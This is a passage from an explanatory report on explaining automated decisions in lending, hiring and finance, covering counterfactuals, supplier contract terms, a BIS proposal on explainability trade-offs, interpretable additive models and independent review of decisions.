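Supporters of counterfactuals can reply that critics expect them to do too much. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, who in 2017 proposed using them to explain automated decisions, argued that they could help people contest decisions without anyone having to inspect the model's internal workings. Huang and Grote accept that a single counterfactual is easy to produce, works with any model, and uses a kind of reasoning that children develop between the ages of about five and twelve. A counterfactual can suggest what to investigate, and a review can then establish whether the decision was wrong.

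A second reply is that critics apply a double standard, because organisations seldom have to explain people's decisions in such detail. Some philosophers therefore reject a general right to explanation or would rather have independent bodies test models for safety, much as regulators test medicines. Such testing could protect people who would never think of challenging a decision. But it would not help Aisha, because a model that passes every test can still receive the wrong data about her.

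The case for current techniques is strongest where the duty to explain is narrow. A company can use SHAP to select the principal reasons for a US refusal letter, and a counterfactual can show an applicant what would have changed the result. Neither use resolves the objection that a company may send one of these explanations and treat the right to contest the decision as satisfied.

### When another company holds the evidence

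An organisation may know which explanation it must give and still be unable to produce it. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, an analysis for the privacy association IAPP, Jankov and Piernot (2026) describe this as a gap between legal responsibility and technical evidence. When software screens out a job candidate, the employer, the software supplier, the cloud company and the developer of the underlying model may each hold part of the record. Companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, retrieved documents, thresholds or later processing that shaped the result.

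The problem is common in finance. A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found that about half of firms only partly understood the AI they used, because of third-party models. A deployer can close much of the gap before it signs a contract:

| Evidence the deployer may need | Contract term |
|---|---|
| The data used about the person | The supplier returns a copy with each result, including data it added |
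| The main influences on a score | The supplier provides attributions, their units and the comparison group |
| The version and settings that produced the result | Every response identifies them, and the supplier gives notice of changes |
| A chance to test the decision again | The supplier keeps old versions available until the complaint period ends |
| Proof that the explanation method works | The supplier provides test results and allows an independent audit |

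The contract also needs deadlines, because a company that normally has one month to answer a GDPR request cannot wait six weeks for its supplier. A recruitment software company can't promise access to old versions of another developer's model unless it has secured that access itself, so the deployer should also ask to see its terms with that developer.

A small customer may have little power to negotiate with a large AI company, but it can choose a supplier that offers these terms as standard, or avoid using the service for decisions it must explain.

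### A proposal to trade explanation for performance

Regulators face a similar choice when a complex model performs well but nobody can explain it fully. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) examine this choice in *Managing explanations*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. The paper gives its authors' views, not BIS policy.

A review of guidelines on model risk from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US found that few mentioned explainability, but many of the requirements depended on it. Boards had to understand models well enough to challenge them, developers had to document the theory and assumptions, and validators had to judge whether the design was sound. A bank cannot do all of this in the usual way for a neural network with billions of parameters. The rules also create a circular problem, because a model that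 is hard to explain gets a higher risk rating, which brings closer scrutiny and a greater need for explanation.

The guidelines differed on third-party models. The UAE did not allow a bank to treat one as fit for purpose unless the bank fully understood it. Japan allowed validation based on the best information available, and the US allowed banks to rely more on testing outputs and comparing models. The review covers the US guidance that the agencies replaced in April 2026.

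Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that a bank should first justify a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones under widely varying conditions. If the complex model is clearly and significantly better, and falls only slightly short of the standard for explanation, supervisors could allow it with safeguards. These include frequent stability tests, continuous monitoring, human oversight and circuit breakers that stop the model in extreme conditions. In high-impact uses, the bank would also have to be ready to withdraw the model quickly.

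For models that help set the capital a bank must hold against losses, one suggestion is to allow them only for certain types of exposure or to set a stricter output floor. Suppose the standard method requires 100 million euros, the bank's model calculates 60 million, and the floor is 80 percent of the standard amount. The bank must then hold 80 million, which limits the damage if the model underestimates the risk.

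The proposal is sensible where the main risk is a financial loss that the bank can measure and limit. But it does not define what counts as a small shortfall in explanation or a significant gain in performance, so a bank could use it to justify almost any model. Good results on past data are also weak evidence of how a model will perform in unfamiliar conditions. More importantly, a supervisor can relax its own guidance but cannot waive an applicant's rights under Regulation B or the GDPR.

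### What to do when the explanation falls short

#### Use a model that people can read

A scorecard adds up points, as SCHUFA's new score does. An additive model is more flexible because it gives each input its own curve:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here each f converts one input into a contribution. Anyone with the model can plot each f and read off the exact contributions, without using SHAP or LIME to approximate the model.

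A basic additive model cannot represent the extra effect that some inputs have in combination. In the invented lending example, an additive model that matched the risks for people with neither problem or only one would predict 0.33 for the applicant with both, instead of 0.40. The decision for this applicant would still be to refuse the loan. If the combination mattered for other decisions, the developer could add a term for that pair of inputs.

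On tabular data, an interpretable model is often only slightly less accurate than a complex one. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues compared models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. An additive model with some paired terms reached an AUC of 0.858, against 0.846 for a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. The additive model's curves also showed that it treated asthma as lowering the risk of death. Patients with asthma had done well because hospitals gave them intensive care, so using the model to decide who could go home would have been dangerous.

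Freiesleben and colleagues' German credit trees give a similar result. A tree with at most three levels was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for a much larger one. But the test used only 200 cases, and a lender would not normally use a tree that fits its training data as closely as the larger one did. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect complex models to perform better in some cases, though they cite Canadian work that questions whether this is always true. A lender should therefore measure the difference on its own data before accepting a model it cannot explain.

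There are fewer alternatives for language models. In February 2026, the start-up Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, which passes its predictions through concepts that people can inspect. The company says it has about 90 percent of the capability of existing models. That overall figure does not show how much accuracy an employer would lose when screening CVs, so the employer would have to test the model on that task. The employer would often do better to use a language model only to extract facts from each CV, let recruiters check them, and score the candidates with a published points table.

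#### Limit what the model can decide

An organisation can also keep the complex model but give it a smaller role. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors, whose guidance the BIS paper summarises, suggests that insurers could use complex AI only to challenge or fine-tune traditional models. A lender could let its model approve clear cases and send all the others to staff. The lender would need to check whether one group waits longer or is refused more often as a result. It would still have to give an explanation under the Consumer Credit Directive if the model's assessment formed part of the decision.

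Output limits reduce the harm from an error that nobody has explained. An insurer might prevent a model from raising any premium by more than 10 percent without approval, and a company might cap the payments an agent can make in a day. These limits suit frequent decisions whose consequences can be reversed. They do not help a job applicant whom the model wrongly rejects, because a single rejection causes the full harm.

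#### Review the decision independently

A reviewer can decide the case again without first seeing the model's score or explanation. This differs from asking an employee to approve each output, which often fails to catch errors. The reviewer should confirm the data with the person affected, consider new evidence and have the authority to reverse the decision.

The organisation should also review a random sample of decisions that nobody challenged. If reviewers reverse 20 of 100 unchallenged refusals, the problem affects many people who never complain, so correcting individual cases is not enough. Even a good review does not replace a required explanation, because people need to know what happened before they can decide whether to ask for a review.

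#### Do not deploy the model

Some gaps in an explanation leave no acceptable way to use the model for the intended decision. A US lender that cannot identify the specific reasons for a refusal cannot comply with Regulation B, however accurate its model is. Freiesleben and colleagues question whether an organisation should automate a decision at all if it cannot give people enough information to contest it. If a supplier promises to add explanations later, the organisation should not use the model until it has tested them, because the promise does not help people who are refused in the meantime.
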